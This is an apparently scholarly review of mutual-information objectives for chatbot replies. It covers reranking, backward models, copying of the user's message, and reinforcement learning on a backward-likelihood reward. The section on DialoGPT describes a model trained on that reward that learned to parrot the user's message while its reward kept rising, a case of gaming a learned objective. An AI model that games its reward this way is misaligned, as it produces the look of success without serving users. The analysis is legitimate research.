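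The researchers traced the difference to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and look at what followed it. When they adjusted one layer to favour recent words, the model's accuracy moved closer to that of people. A backward model reads the reply and then predicts the message, so when the reply is a copy, induction heads can reproduce the message word by word. DialoGPT's backward model came from the same family of networks.

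That makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that backward models score copies too highly. The passages in the experiment did repeat, so GPT-2's prediction of repetition was correct. Predicting repetition is an error only when a reply shares words with a message it is unlikely to have followed. Vaidya and colleagues also used exact repetitions longer than most chat messages, and they did not test replies.

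An identity in the 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues limits how far model error can explain copying. If q(S|T) is the learned backward model, then

I(S;T) = H(S) + average of log q(S|T) + average of KL(p(S|T) ‖ q(S|T))

The averages are taken over the system's own replies, and p(S|T) is the true probability of the message given such a reply. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative, so a learned model cannot overstate mutual information on average. It understates mutual information most for replies whose message it fails to recover. The estimate is close when the system copies consistently, because a good copying mechanism recovers the message almost exactly, but the model may miss much of the connection between message and reply when the system gives short, indirect answers.

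On average, then, model error can favour copying by underrating answers, but it cannot overstate the mutual information of copying. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that a good backward model is hard to learn and may itself be bland, predicting much the same message whatever the reply. Single pairs can still score too high, which matters for reranking because the system compares single replies.

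A better backward model would address only one of the two causes. It would give less undeserved credit for shared words and recognise more good answers, but a verbatim copy would still reach the upper limit. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the p(S|T) term caused the copying they saw, but they also measured more copying with MMI-antiLM, which has no backward model. This fits the explanation that the objective itself favours copies, since the two forms are equivalent when the probabilities are exact. The evidence isn't conclusive, because MMI-antiLM has errors of its own.

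### Rare echoes and the forward term

Word-for-word echoes are rare in most human conversation, but rarity counts against a reply only through its forward probability, which has no weight when λ is 1. If the near-copy occurs only after this one question, then p(S|T) = 1 however seldom anyone says it, and its pointwise mutual information is at the upper limit.

The near-copy can even benefit from being rare. The example kept its general probability at 10⁻⁹ for both echo rates. If the question instead has a probability of 10⁻⁶, people echo it with probability 10⁻⁵, and nothing else prompts the same reply, the near-copy's general probability is 10⁻¹¹. The range in which the short answer wins then shrinks from 0.35–0.60 to 0.35–0.43.

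At lower values of λ, the forward term protects against copying if the forward model gives copies a low probability. But Zhou and colleagues thought that copying part of the last utterance was likely to score well on p(T|S) too. Human echo rates don't settle the question, because a trained model can copy more than people do. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) describes excessive copying of the dialogue history as a known fault of generative dialogue models, including those with no MMI objective.

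Machine translation provides more detailed evidence. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that 1.1 to 2.0 per cent of the training pairs in two standard collections had a "translation" that was largely a copy of the source sentence. For English to French, copies made up 2.6 per cent of the output with greedy search and 3.5 per cent with a beam of 20. To see why, they had the model score a complete copy of each source sentence. The first copied word had a low probability, in line with the share of copies in the training data, but after three tokens the model gave each further copied word a probability close to 1.

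If dialogue models behave similarly, most of the drop in a copy's likelihood given the message comes at the start. But its general probability keeps falling with every word, so the reward for rarity grows with length. Suppose the message in the invented example were about twice as long, with a near-copy whose general probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and the echo probability stayed at 10⁻⁵. The near-copy would then overtake "I don't know" at a λ of about 0.23, and the short answer would not win at any λ. At the original length, with the same echo probability, the short answer won over a wide range of λ.

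Widening the beam also makes copies easier for the search to find. Ott and colleagues explain that beam search can produce a copy only if the beam is wide enough to keep the copy's improbable first word. When they added copies to a clean training set, 1 per cent lowered BLEU by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that when about 10 per cent of the training examples were copies, so were about 50 per cent of beam-search outputs. With the same training data, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the translation most similar to the model's other samples, produced copies less than 10 per cent of the time. The search procedure therefore caused much of the increase.

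These results apply only partly to conversation. Copies in translation data are mostly collection errors and need no change of wording, whereas a near-copy in conversation often has to change "you" to "I". The results do show that a small share of copies in the training data can become a larger share in the output.

The list of candidates also protects against copying during reranking, because the system can't choose a copy that the forward model never produced. With 16 independent samples, a reply of probability 10⁻³ appears in about 1.6 per cent of lists, and one of probability 10⁻⁵ in about one list in 6,000. Real lists contain more copying than these figures suggest, because a message has many possible near-copies and their probabilities add up. The protection also depends on keeping the forward model fixed, since training on the backward likelihood changes that model and can make copying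 common.

### Separating relevance from new information

Repeating someone's words can be part of a good reply. In *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (2021), Demszky, Liu and colleagues studied uptake, which is how speakers build on what someone else has said. They asked experienced teachers and classroom observers to rate 2,246 exchanges from primary-school mathematics lessons. In one exchange, a pupil said "There's not enough seeds." The teacher repeated the sentence, which showed that they had listened, and then moved the lesson on by asking how the pupil knew that certain answers made no sense. The raters marked this as high uptake.

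The researchers compared a count of repeated words with a measure of dependence, the score of a classifier trained to tell a teacher's real reply from a randomly chosen one, given the pupil's remark. The share of the pupil's words that the teacher repeated correlated with the ratings at 0.523, and the classifier's score correlated at 0.540. In these lessons, the count of shared words captured most of what the classifier detected.

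The measures differed more in written one-to-one tutoring, which is closer to using a chatbot. There the classifier's score had a small but statistically significant association with student satisfaction, while the association for repeated words was close to zero. Demszky and colleagues suggest that repetition helps in a classroom because everyone needs to hear what the pupil said. In a written exchange, both people can assume that the other has read their words. A measure of relevance can therefore give different results from a measure of repetition, although neither shows whether the reply adds anything new.

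*A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (2018) distinguishes a summary's relevance, which is how far it reduces uncertainty about its source, from its informativeness, which is how far it changes what the reader already knows. In a conversation, a copy of the user's message could score very high on relevance but would add nothing to the user's knowledge.

*Human-like informative conversations* (Paranjape and Manning, 2021) applied a similar separation to dialogue. Paranjape and Manning started from the linguists' "given-new contract", under which speakers connect what they say to what the listener already knows and then add something new. In a collection of telephone conversations, they found that speakers acknowledged the previous turn in 70 per cent of the turns in which they used specific facts.

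Their chatbot received both the conversation so far, S, and a fact to work into its reply, F. Ordinary pointwise mutual information measured the reply's connection to both inputs together, so a reply could score well by copying the fact and ignoring the conversation. To isolate each connection, Paranjape and Manning used conditional versions:

- dependence on the conversation: log p(T|S,F) − log p(T|F)
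- dependence on the fact: log p(T|S,F) − log p(T|S)

One reply in their example copied most of the supplied fact, and another first responded to the user and then introduced it.

| Reply | Mutual information with both inputs | Mutual information with the conversation | Dependence on the conversation, given the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the fact | 150 | 18 | 4 |
| Responds, then gives the fact | 87 | 18 | 14 |

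The total favours the copied fact by a wide margin. Mutual information with the conversation alone cannot distinguish the replies, because the copied fact was on the same topic as the conversation. The conditional measure shows that the second reply drew more on what the user had said.

Human judges compared the replies in pairs. When two replies depended about equally on the fact, the judges chose the one that depended more on the conversation as the better acknowledgement in 74 per cent of decided cases. Paranjape and Manning then built a selection rule that replaced the reply with the highest total score if it had little connection to the conversation and an acceptable alternative had a strong one. The rule changed the choice for only about 10 per cent of test items. For those items, judges preferred the alternative in 60 per cent of 99 decided comparisons, though they often disagreed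 about overall quality.

The experiments also tested how useful ordinary mutual information was for choosing a reply. The highest-scoring candidate beat a random one from the lower half of the list 74 per cent of the time. It beat a random one from the upper half only 52 per cent of the time, which was not a statistically significant advantage. The scores helped to filter out bad replies but were of little use for predicting which of the better ones people would prefer.

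The conditional measures show whether a reply's content comes from the conversation or the fact, but they do not prevent copying from either. A reply that repeated the user's last remark would score highly for dependence on the conversation, because the fact alone would not predict it. A reply that copied the fact would score highly for dependence on the fact, though the user might learn something from it.

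## Bland and copied replies after reranking

A reranker can only choose from its list of candidates, so if they are all stock replies, the system gives a stock reply at any value of λ. For "What is your name?", the film-dialogue model of Li and colleagues ranked four stock replies highest: "I don't know", "I don't know!", "I don't know, sir" and "Oh, my god!" Reranking only those four could not have produced a name, but the full list contained names further down. Under MMI, the sample output for the same question begins with "Blue!", "Peter" and "Tyler", although the paper is inconsistent about whether MMI-bidi or MMI-antiLM produced it.

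### Lists with few good answers

Li and colleagues thought this limit explained why MMI-bidi gained less than MMI-antiLM on film dialogue. They suggested that film lines are more concise and carry more information than tweets, which makes the original reply harder to match and pushes the model towards safe answers. In their samples, the likelihood model answered simple messages such as "How are you doing?" sensibly, but its answers became duller as the messages grew more complex. Copying also earns the largest reward when messages are long and unusual. For these messages, a reranker's list may contain stock replies and near-copies but few real answers.

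A longer list helps only if the extra candidates differ. If a forward model gives a suitable and specific reply 5 per cent of the time, a list of 16 independent samples contains at least one such reply in 56 per cent of cases, and a list of 64 in 96 per cent. If the rate is only 0.5 per cent, the figures are 8 and 27 per cent. Beam search offers less variety than this calculation assumes, because many of its candidates are variants of one another. In their 2017 work on decoding, Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Shao and others in which reranking helped short replies but not long ones.

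Each extra candidate also needs another run of the backward model. Yin and colleagues needed 64 runs for every mathematics problem, each using about as much compute as generating a solution. And a longer list is more likely to include a near-copy.

Another way to avoid a bland candidate list is to take candidates from non-conversational text, which contains far fewer generic sentences than conversations do. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes a system that treats every sentence in a large collection of such text as a possible reply and ranks them all with a backward model. The system works well only if the collection contains a suitable reply.

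### How much the MMI systems copied

Zhou and colleagues measured how reranking affected copying on two collections. They trained a transformer on DailyDialog, which contains about 13,000 everyday English conversations with an average of 7.9 turns. They also trained a recurrent network, an older type of network, on 1.8 million turns of film dialogue from OpenSubtitles, using the two preceding sentences as the history. The models were small, with layers a quarter as wide as those of the DialoGPT model that Zhang and colleagues used for reranking.

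They measured overlap, the share of a reply's tokens that also occur in the last utterance. The table gives overlap and distinct-2 as percentages, averaged over five runs. It includes two systems without MMI. CVAE, a conditional variational autoencoder, uses a random variable to vary its replies. Inverse adversarial training, Zhou and colleagues' own method, rewards replies that become less likely when the dialogue history changes.

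| System | DailyDialog distinct-2 | DailyDialog overlap | OpenSubtitles distinct-2 | OpenSubtitles overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.28 | 15.6 | 5.37 | 22.5 |
| MMI-antiLM | 11.27 | 26.7 | 11.35 | 30.1 |
| MMI-bidi | 9.29 | 31.5 | 12.11 | 37.8 |
| CVAE | 9.41 | 17.7 | 10.13 | 22.5 |
| Inverse adversarial training | 9.81 | 15.4 | 10.16 | 20.8 |

MMI-bidi doubled the overlap on DailyDialog and raised it by about two thirds on OpenSubtitles. Distinct-2 alone would have shown a clear improvement. Copying raises that score because users write different messages, and a chatbot that repeats them produces output as varied as theirs.

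However, replies can become more varied without copying much more from the user. On DailyDialog, CVAE reached about the same distinct-2 as MMI-bidi with an overlap only two points above the likelihood model's. Under MMI-bidi, the share of very common words and punctuation in the replies fell from 67.4 to 63.1 per cent, so its extra overlap did not come from using words such as "the" and "you" more often, which any two sentences are likely to share.

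The published samples illustrate the higher figures. For the message "You haven't seen my company car, have you?", the likelihood model generated a reply saying it didn't know what the other person was talking about, while MMI-bidi generated "I haven't seen your company car, have you?" Eight of the ten tokens in the MMI-bidi reply, counting punctuation, occur in the message, and the final tag question makes no sense from the person answering. For a patient who had just heard a diagnosis of influenza, MMI-bidi generated the reply "I do not want to have the influenza and the throat."

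A third sample is harder to fault. A customer told a shop assistant about a sheet bought there the day before, and MMI-bidi generated the reply "What is wrong with this sheet bought here yesterday?" Half of the reply's tokens come from the customer, but the question is reasonable and moves the conversation on. The overlap score counts these shared words the same way as the ones about the company car.

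Zhou and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to chat with each DailyDialog system for 50 utterances and rate it from 1 to 5 on fluency, consistency and diversity. Fluency was how human the text seemed, and consistency was how closely it related to the conversation history. Diversity was closer to informativeness, as it covered whether the replies gave specific information and avoided being dull and repetitive.

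| System | Fluency | Consistency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.83 | 2.69 | 3.05 |
| MMI-antiLM | 2.73 | 2.78 | 3.10 |
| MMI-bidi | 2.80 | 2.82 | 3.02 |
| CVAE | 2.93 | 2.91 | 3.19 |
| Inverse adversarial training | 3.02 | 3.05 | 3.34 |

Rated diversity barely changed, at 3.02 with MMI-bidi and 3.05 without it, although distinct-2 had risen by almost half. Zhou and colleagues attributed this mainly to repeated words, which the raters found uninformative. Consistency rose slightly, from 2.69 to 2.82. A system that repeats the user's words would produce this pattern, since its replies stay on topic but add little.

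The differences between MMI and plain likelihood are small, and Zhou and colleagues mark only their own method's advantage as statistically significant, so the ratings are better evidence that MMI brought no large gain than that it did harm. They were also promoting their own method and had little reason to tune the MMI systems carefully. They report neither λ nor the number of candidates, and either could change how much a reranker copies.

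### Copying without a backward model

The backward term p(S|T), which Zhou and colleagues suspect, can't be the whole explanation for the higher overlap, because MMI-antiLM lacks that term and still raised overlap by 11.1 points on DailyDialog and 7.6 on OpenSubtitles. MMI-bidi, which includes the term, raised it by 15.9 and 15.3 points.

The remaining differences of 4.8 and 7.7 points may come from the backward model, but only if the two forms gave mutual information a similar weight. A single experiment can't settle this unless the weights are known. The paper also describes the system inconsistently. In one passage, the system subtracts the backward score, which would discourage copying, but this is probably a mistake because another passage describes the usual combination.

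The copies could also have come from the forward model. When MMI lowers the scores of the stock replies at the top of a candidate list, the replies below them move up, and some of those may repeat the message. Choosing replies at random from the same lists would show how much copying the lists already contained. Measuring overlap with the message at several values of λ would then show how much each scoring term added. Zhou and colleagues ran neither test, so their results show that both MMI systems copied more than the likelihood model but don't identify the cause.

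Systems can also copy their input without an MMI objective. Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, treated replying to a tweet as a translation task and trained standard translation software on 1.3 million Twitter conversations. The software learned to "parrot back the input". When a user wrote about slowly making a soup that smelled gorgeous, it replied "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!"

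Ritter and colleagues explained that messages and replies are in the same language and that any message allows a wide range of replies. No particular reply is strongly associated with the word "soup", so the word most strongly associated with it is "soup" itself. This is the logic of mutual information applied to single words and phrases. The example doesn't rule out the backward likelihood as a cause of copying, because translation software of this kind scores phrases in both directions. Ritter and colleagues had to filter out phrase pairs in which one phrase contained the other and add a penalty for shared words. Li and colleagues later compared MMI with two translation-based systems, including this one.

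*Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev, 2017), from the company behind the Replika chatbot, is a cleaner case. It describes a system that picks its reply from a fixed collection. Two networks turn the message and each candidate into vectors, and the system chooses the candidate whose vector points in the most similar direction. The researchers trained it on 79 million pairs of tweets and replies to score real replies above random ones.

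Fedorenko and colleagues tested their system by including the users' own messages among more than a thousand candidate replies. On average, the system ranked the message being answered between first and second. In one example, it answered "What is the purpose of living?" with "What is the purpose of existence?" The researchers reasoned that the network had learned to look for similar meaning because messages and replies often share concepts. When they added the messages to the wrong answers shown in training, the message being answered dropped to about twentieth place. No part of this system predicts the message from the reply, so copying doesn't require a backward model.

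Plain likelihood training can also produce copying. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* includes experiments on conversations in which one speaker consults Wikipedia passages. In the human replies, 16.0 per cent of word sequences also occurred in the preceding conversation or the passages, compared with 44.1 per cent in the replies of a model trained only on likelihood. Much of the model's copied text came from Wikipedia rather than the user, so the result is stronger evidence that these networks copy readily than that they repeat the user's words.

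### How much repetition is normal

Zhou and colleagues report no overlap figure for the human replies in either collection, so it is unclear whether 31.5 per cent is too high or 15.6 per cent is too low.

Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Attribution and Alignment*, provide a rough standard from two collections of transcribed speech, one of speakers guiding a partner along a route on a map and the other of pairs chatting by telephone. On average, 13 per cent of the words in a turn also occurred in an earlier turn it was compared with. That is close to the likelihood model's 15.6 per cent on DailyDialog and less than half the figure for MMI-bidi.

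The comparison is loose because Molnar and colleagues left out punctuation, which Zhou and colleagues may have counted, and looked back over as many as nine turns, including the speaker's own. Speech also contains many very short turns that share no words with what came before, and the typical turn had an overlap of about zero. Molnar and colleagues cite earlier findings that people generally prefer a chatbot that picks up some of their wording, but that too much sounds unnatural. A system that avoided all shared words would therefore also be a poor one.

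Another problem with both of Zhou and colleagues' datasets is that some test examples also appear in the training data. In *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) found that 23 per cent of the test examples in DailyDialog and 34 per cent in one version of OpenSubtitles were identical to training examples. A small language model scored about 34 BLEU on the original DailyDialog test set and about 8 after Wen and colleagues removed the duplicates and near-duplicates.

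Zhou and colleagues drew their own sample of OpenSubtitles, so the second figure may not apply to it. Where duplicates remain, a model can reproduce a memorized human reply, along with whatever overlap that reply had. The overlap figures might then be closer to the human figures than they would be for new messages. Nobody has repeated the copying measurements on the cleaned collections, and there is no obvious reason to expect the duplicates to affect every system equally.

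### Ranking the same candidates by different scores

Ranking the same candidate replies with several scores is a fairer test of the backward likelihood. Bao, He and colleagues (2020) did this in *PLATO-2*. They took 100 Chinese conversations, retrieved ten candidate replies for each from a commercial chatbot, and had crowdworkers mark which ones were coherent with the conversation. They then ranked the candidates with three models of 336 million parameters each. The backward likelihood put a coherent reply first in 61 per cent of conversations, the forward likelihood in 70 per cent, and a classifier trained to tell real replies from random ones in 75 per cent.

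With only 100 conversations, the difference between two of these figures has a standard error of roughly 7 points. The forward model's lead over the backward model could easily be chance, but the classifier's 14-point lead is harder to dismiss. Bao and colleagues complained that the backward score tends to choose replies that overlap heavily with the context, but they published no overlap figures for this test. They also tried each score only on its own. Combining the forward and backward scores at roughly equal weight, as Li and colleagues did, might have worked better than either.

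The classifier's result bears on the cause of copying. Suppose that a classifier sees real and random replies equally often. If its probabilities are exact, the probability it gives to "real" is

p(T|S) / [p(T|S) + p(T)]

A perfect classifier's score increases with p(T|S) / p(T), whose logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, so it would rank the candidates in the same order as a perfect backward model. If the 14-point gap is real, it must therefore come from how well the two networks learned.

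Bao and colleagues had removed from their training data messages that overlapped heavily with the message they answered. Near-copies almost never followed their own messages in the remaining data, so exact probabilities would have given them low scores. If the complaint about overlap describes their own backward model, that model learned to favor shared words with almost no near-copies in its training data. Its errors would then explain the copying better than the objective does. In ordinary conversation data, both the model's errors and the objective may contribute.

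*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a seemingly opposite result for DialoGPT and its backward model. In one task, the models had to find the real reply to a message when it was mixed with 19 taken from elsewhere. In another, they had to predict which of two machine-written replies people preferred.

| Task | Chance | Forward | Backward |
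|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply among random ones, DailyDialog | 5% | 17.6% | 45.7% |
| Real reply among random ones, Twitter | 5% | 10.7% | 44.0% |
| Preferred machine-written reply | 50% | 53.9% | 54.8% |

The backward model was far better at finding the real reply. It must have used more than shared words, because a standard keyword-matching method found only 18.2 per cent of the real replies on DailyDialog. Both models were close to chance at predicting preferences, with standard errors of about 3 points. A ranker that Gao and colleagues trained on Reddit votes and replies, combined with a model of how human a reply seems, predicted 79.2 per cent of the preferences.

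These results are compatible with PLATO-2's because the studies differed in their candidates and in what counted as a correct answer. The backward likelihood is good at rejecting random replies, which are mostly off topic. A commercial chatbot has already chosen candidates that suit the conversation, so the backward likelihood has less to reject. Paranjape and Manning likewise found that mutual information filtered out bad replies but could hardly separate the better ones. Gao and colleagues also counted only the reply a person actually gave as correct, so a bland reply was usually wrong. Crowdworkers who judge coherence may well accept "I don't know", which helps the forward model.

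Tests with random replies are also unlikely to reveal copying, because a reply written for another message seldom repeats the message being answered. Fedorenko and colleagues thought this was why earlier research had paid so little attention to copying.

### Why other raters preferred MMI

Human judges preferred MMI in Li and colleagues' experiments and in the DialoGPT experiments. These results disagree with those of Zhou and colleagues partly because the researchers asked their judges for different things. Li and colleagues told judges to prefer the reply that was more specific to the message, and a near-copy is very specific. The DialoGPT judges rated relevance and informativeness separately, but they only compared pairs of single replies. Zhou and colleagues' raters held whole conversations and were told to mark down repeated information. In PLATO-2's main evaluations, a reply that only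 repeated the context scored zero for both coherence and informativeness.

The systems probably copied to different degrees as well. Li and colleagues tuned their weights on BLEU. A near-copy of the message usually shares few word sequences with the replies that people wrote, so the tuning would tend to avoid weights that select many near-copies. Their paper prints 17 randomly chosen replies from the two MMI systems, and none is a near-copy. This is only weak evidence that near-copies were rare, because if one reply in ten were a near-copy, a random sample of 17 would still contain none about 17 per cent of the time.

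Zhang and colleagues gave the backward likelihood full weight when they reranked DialoGPT's replies, which should favour copying most. The candidate list limited the risk because it held only 16 replies, all from a much stronger forward model. They had also removed the blandest replies, about 1 per cent of the total, from that model's training data, so the lists probably contained more real answers. Neither they nor Li and colleagues measured how much the replies overlapped with the messages, and some of the replies their judges preferred may have borrowed heavily from the message.

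DialoGPT did worse in longer conversations. Bao and colleagues had each chatbot talk to itself for ten utterances and asked crowdworkers to rate the results from 0 to 2. DialoGPT scored 0.72 for coherence, 0.34 for whether the rater would like to keep talking to it and 0.10 for seeming human. Its coherence was higher, between 1.12 and 1.28, when it gave single replies to existing conversations. Blender, a chatbot from Facebook, was about as coherent in both settings, scoring 1.77 to 1.80 for single replies and 1.86 in conversation with itself.

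Bao and colleagues blamed the backward score for making DialoGPT repetitive. When a system talks to itself, it receives each copied reply as its next message, so one copy can lead to another. But Bao and colleagues didn't test DialoGPT without the backward score, and Blender also differed from DialoGPT in size and training data. DialoGPT was rated much lower in longer exchanges than in single replies, but the ratings don't show how much of the decline reranking caused.

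## Training on the backward likelihood

Reranking leaves the forward model unchanged, so a list of bland candidates still produces a bland reply. From 2016, researchers tried training the forward model itself to produce replies with a high backward likelihood.

### Turning the score into a reward

Ordinary training compares the model's output with a reply that a person gave. A backward model supplies only a score for whatever reply the chatbot produces, and because choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, the optimiser can't trace the score back through the words to the network's weights. Policy gradient avoids this difficulty. One update has four steps:

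1. The forward model receives a message S and samples a reply T.
2. The backward model reads the reply and computes log q(S|T), the log-probability it gives to the message. This is the reward.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline b, often the average reward of the samples.
4. The optimiser makes the sampled reply more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

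The method works because the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. The gradient of the average reward is therefore itself an average over sampled replies:

average of [log q(S|T) − b] × gradient of log p(T|S)

The baseline reduces noise without changing this average, since the probabilities of all replies always add up to one.

Suppose that the model samples two replies to "What is your name?" The backward model assigns the question a log-probability of −9 given "I don't know" and −2 given "My name is John". With a baseline of −5.5, the update lowers the probability of the first reply and raises that of the second with equal weight, without using a human reply.

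### Simulated conversations with three rewards

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) trained a chatbot in this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. They started with a recurrent network trained by maximum likelihood on about 80 million subtitle examples. Their first reward added the forward and backward log-likelihoods for each reply, both computed by previously trained models and each divided by the length of the text it scored. Without the division by length, the reply with the highest reward would be the one that MMI-bidi chooses with λ at 0.5. At first, they applied the reward only to the last tokens of each reply and continued likelihood training on the others. They then extended the reward to the whole reply.

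In a second stage, two virtual agents talked to each other for up to five turns, and the reward had three parts. Half was the mutual-information score. A quarter rewarded turns that were easy to answer, meaning that a likelihood-trained model was unlikely to respond with any of eight dull replies. The last quarter rewarded turns that differed in meaning from the same agent's previous turn. This penalised copying a partner only indirectly, because two agents that copied each other would soon repeat themselves.

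Simulated conversations between the trained agents lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for MMI reranking and 2.68 for plain likelihood. A conversation ended when an agent gave a dull reply or when two successive turns by the same agent shared more than 80 per cent of their words. Two agents that only copied each other would meet the second condition by the third turn, so the longer average is indirect evidence that the trained agents did more than copy.

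Judges preferred the trained system's conversations to those of the reranked system by 72 to 12 per cent. For single replies the margin was only 40 to 36 per cent. Li and colleagues did not evaluate a chatbot trained on the mutual-information reward alone, so the results don't show what that reward contributed. In some conversations, the agents kept asking for each other's name and age. The researchers acknowledged that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and would have preferred rewards from people.

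### A lower bound on mutual information

In their 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues set out to train on mutual information itself. This requires p(S|T), the probability of a message given one of the chatbot's own replies. Computing it would mean adding up the probability of the reply after every message that a user might send. They used a learned backward model, q(S|T), in its place. Mutual information equals H(S) plus the average of log q(S|T) plus the average KL divergence between p and q. The divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

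I(S;T) ≥ H(S) + average of log q(S|T)

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) traces this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). It is called variational because the learned model q can vary, and the bound gets closer to the true mutual information as q gets closer to p. The entropy H(S) depends only on what users write, so raising the average backward log-likelihood raises the bound by the same amount.

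The 2018 paper prints the bound without H(S). The inequality still holds but is uninformative, because log-probabilities are never positive and mutual information is never negative. The omission does not affect training, but including H(S) shows the highest value that training can reach. If the backward model recovers every message with certainty, the second term is zero and the bound equals H(S), which is also the score of a verbatim copy.

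The forward model can raise the bound by producing replies that relate more closely to the messages or replies that are easy for the backward model to decode, such as copies of the messages.

### Adversarial information maximisation

Zhang and colleagues' system, Adversarial Information Maximization (AIM), combined the backward reward with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell human replies from generated ones while the forward model learns to make the two harder to separate. The discriminator turned the message, the human reply and the generated reply into vectors and compared how closely each reply matched the message. The backward reward had a weight of 0.1 in the combined objective, and a small amount of ordinary likelihood training kept the process stable.

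The forward model compressed each message into a vector of 100 numbers, added random noise to vary its output, and generated the reply with a recurrent network. A second version, DAIM, trained the forward and backward models the same way, so the backward model also had a discriminator and received rewards from the forward model.

The researchers trained on 2 million pairs from Reddit and 7 million from Twitter, and tested on 2,000 messages from each. They rebuilt MMI-bidi reranking with the same kind of network for comparison.

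| System | Reddit BLEU | Reddit distinct-2 | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.85 | 0.153 | 0.64 | 0.084 |
| MMI reranking | 1.87 | 0.127 | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Discriminator only | 1.83 | 0.199 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AIM | 2.04 | 0.205 | 0.85 | 0.092 |
| DAIM | 1.93 | 0.220 | 0.81 | 0.137 |

Comparing AIM with the discriminator-only system best shows what the backward reward added. AIM had higher BLEU on both collections, while its distinct-2 was nearly the same on Reddit and lower on Twitter. The reward therefore seems to have made replies more relevant, and most of the gain in variety on Reddit came from the discriminator.

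Seven judges compared each pair of replies to 600 messages. They preferred DAIM to reranking for informativeness by 51.6 to 48.4 per cent and were almost evenly split on relevance. The paper gives a p-value below 0.00001 for the first result, though a simple test on the 4,200 choices would give about 0.04. The judges also preferred DAIM to plain likelihood training for informativeness, by 53.2 to 46.8 per cent. Training on mutual information brought small gains over a much simpler method and took 3.5 times as much computing time as likelihood training.

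Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much the replies overlap with the message, but none of the sample replies in the paper is a near-copy of the message. For example, AIM answered "Why would he throw a lighter at you?" with "Though he didn't use a potato", and DAIM answered a question about missing socks with "Check your pants."

### The transformer that repeated the message

A year later, Yizhe Zhang, the first author of the 2018 paper, led the DialoGPT team, which tried the same kind of training on a transformer. Their paper describes the attempt in only a few sentences. Zhang and colleagues used the backward likelihood as the reward and trained with policy gradient, with the average reward of the samples as the baseline. The reward on messages held out for validation rose steadily, but the model "easily converges to a degenerate locally-optimal solution" in which it simply repeats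 the source (the user's message or the conversation so far). They called the result a parroting model and noted that recurrent networks had not behaved this way.

The model learned to copy new messages as well as those it had seen in training, so the validation reward rose, as it normally does when a model generalizes. This reward was no help in detecting the copying because it was based on the same backward likelihood that the model was training on.

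The paper contains no reward curves, sample replies or copying rates for this experiment, so readers can't tell how quickly the model began to copy or whether it copied every message. It also leaves out the learning rate, the number of updates and the number of training runs. Still, the researchers observed the result first-hand after hoping for a different one, and it agrees with the theory.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that transformers may get stuck in such solutions because they can represent so many functions. A later study of copying, *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024), gives this idea some support. It trained two kinds of network to copy random strings of letters: transformers, which can look back at every earlier token, and networks that compress the input into a fixed-size memory. With strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth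 as many examples as the best fixed-memory network, and an LSTM, the type of recurrent network used in the earlier chatbots, did not learn the task.

However, all the networks eventually learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, and most chat messages are shorter than that. AIM's memory was also large enough in principle. Its 100 numbers, at 32 bits each, could hold about 220 words from its vocabulary of 20,000, and the longest sentence in its Reddit data had 53 words. The recurrent chatbot that Li and colleagues trained in 2016 also had an attention mechanism, which let it look back at the message. Recurrent networks probably learn to copy more slowly, but these chatbots were capable of it.

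The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to architecture. AIM used some likelihood training and a discriminator, which would tend to reject replies that looked unlike human ones. The DialoGPT paper mentions neither for its experiment. The rewards may also have differed, since AIM used log q(S|T), whereas the DialoGPT paper defines the reward as the probability without the logarithm.

Dropping the logarithm would strongly favour copying. Suppose a dull reply gives the message a backward likelihood of 10⁻¹², a relevant reply 10⁻⁹ and a near-copy 0.5. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the relevant reply scores three units higher than the dull one. Without the logarithm, both rewards are practically zero, and almost all of the training signal comes from near-copies. The DialoGPT team may have left out the logarithm only in their description, since they cite the 2018 method. But if they trained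 on the plain probability, the choice of reward could explain as much of the parroting as the choice of network.

### A local or a global optimum

The DialoGPT paper calls the parroting model "locally-optimal", which implies that no small change would improve it but that some other way of replying would earn a higher reward. If the reward is exact mutual information, no other way of replying can earn more, because a verbatim copy already reaches the upper limit, H(S). The same sentence in the paper also says that "mutual information is maximized", which describes a global optimum.

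The term could still be accurate with a learned backward model. This model was trained on real Reddit replies, which included few verbatim copies, so it might assign the message a probability of only 0.3 given a copy and 0.6 given some other reply. The copying model could then be stuck below the best available reward. The average reward at the end of training would have helped settle the question, because a value close to 1, the highest possible probability, would leave almost no room for a better solution.

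Whether copying is a local or the global optimum affects what might fix the problem. More varied sampling or a better optimiser can help a model escape a local optimum, but if copying is the global optimum, they help the model reach it sooner. In that case, copying scores higher on Zhang and colleagues' objective than what they wanted, a relevant reply that also answers the user.

### Why training goes further than reranking

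A copy with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about 1.6 per cent of lists of 16 samples, so reranking can't make the system copy more often than that.

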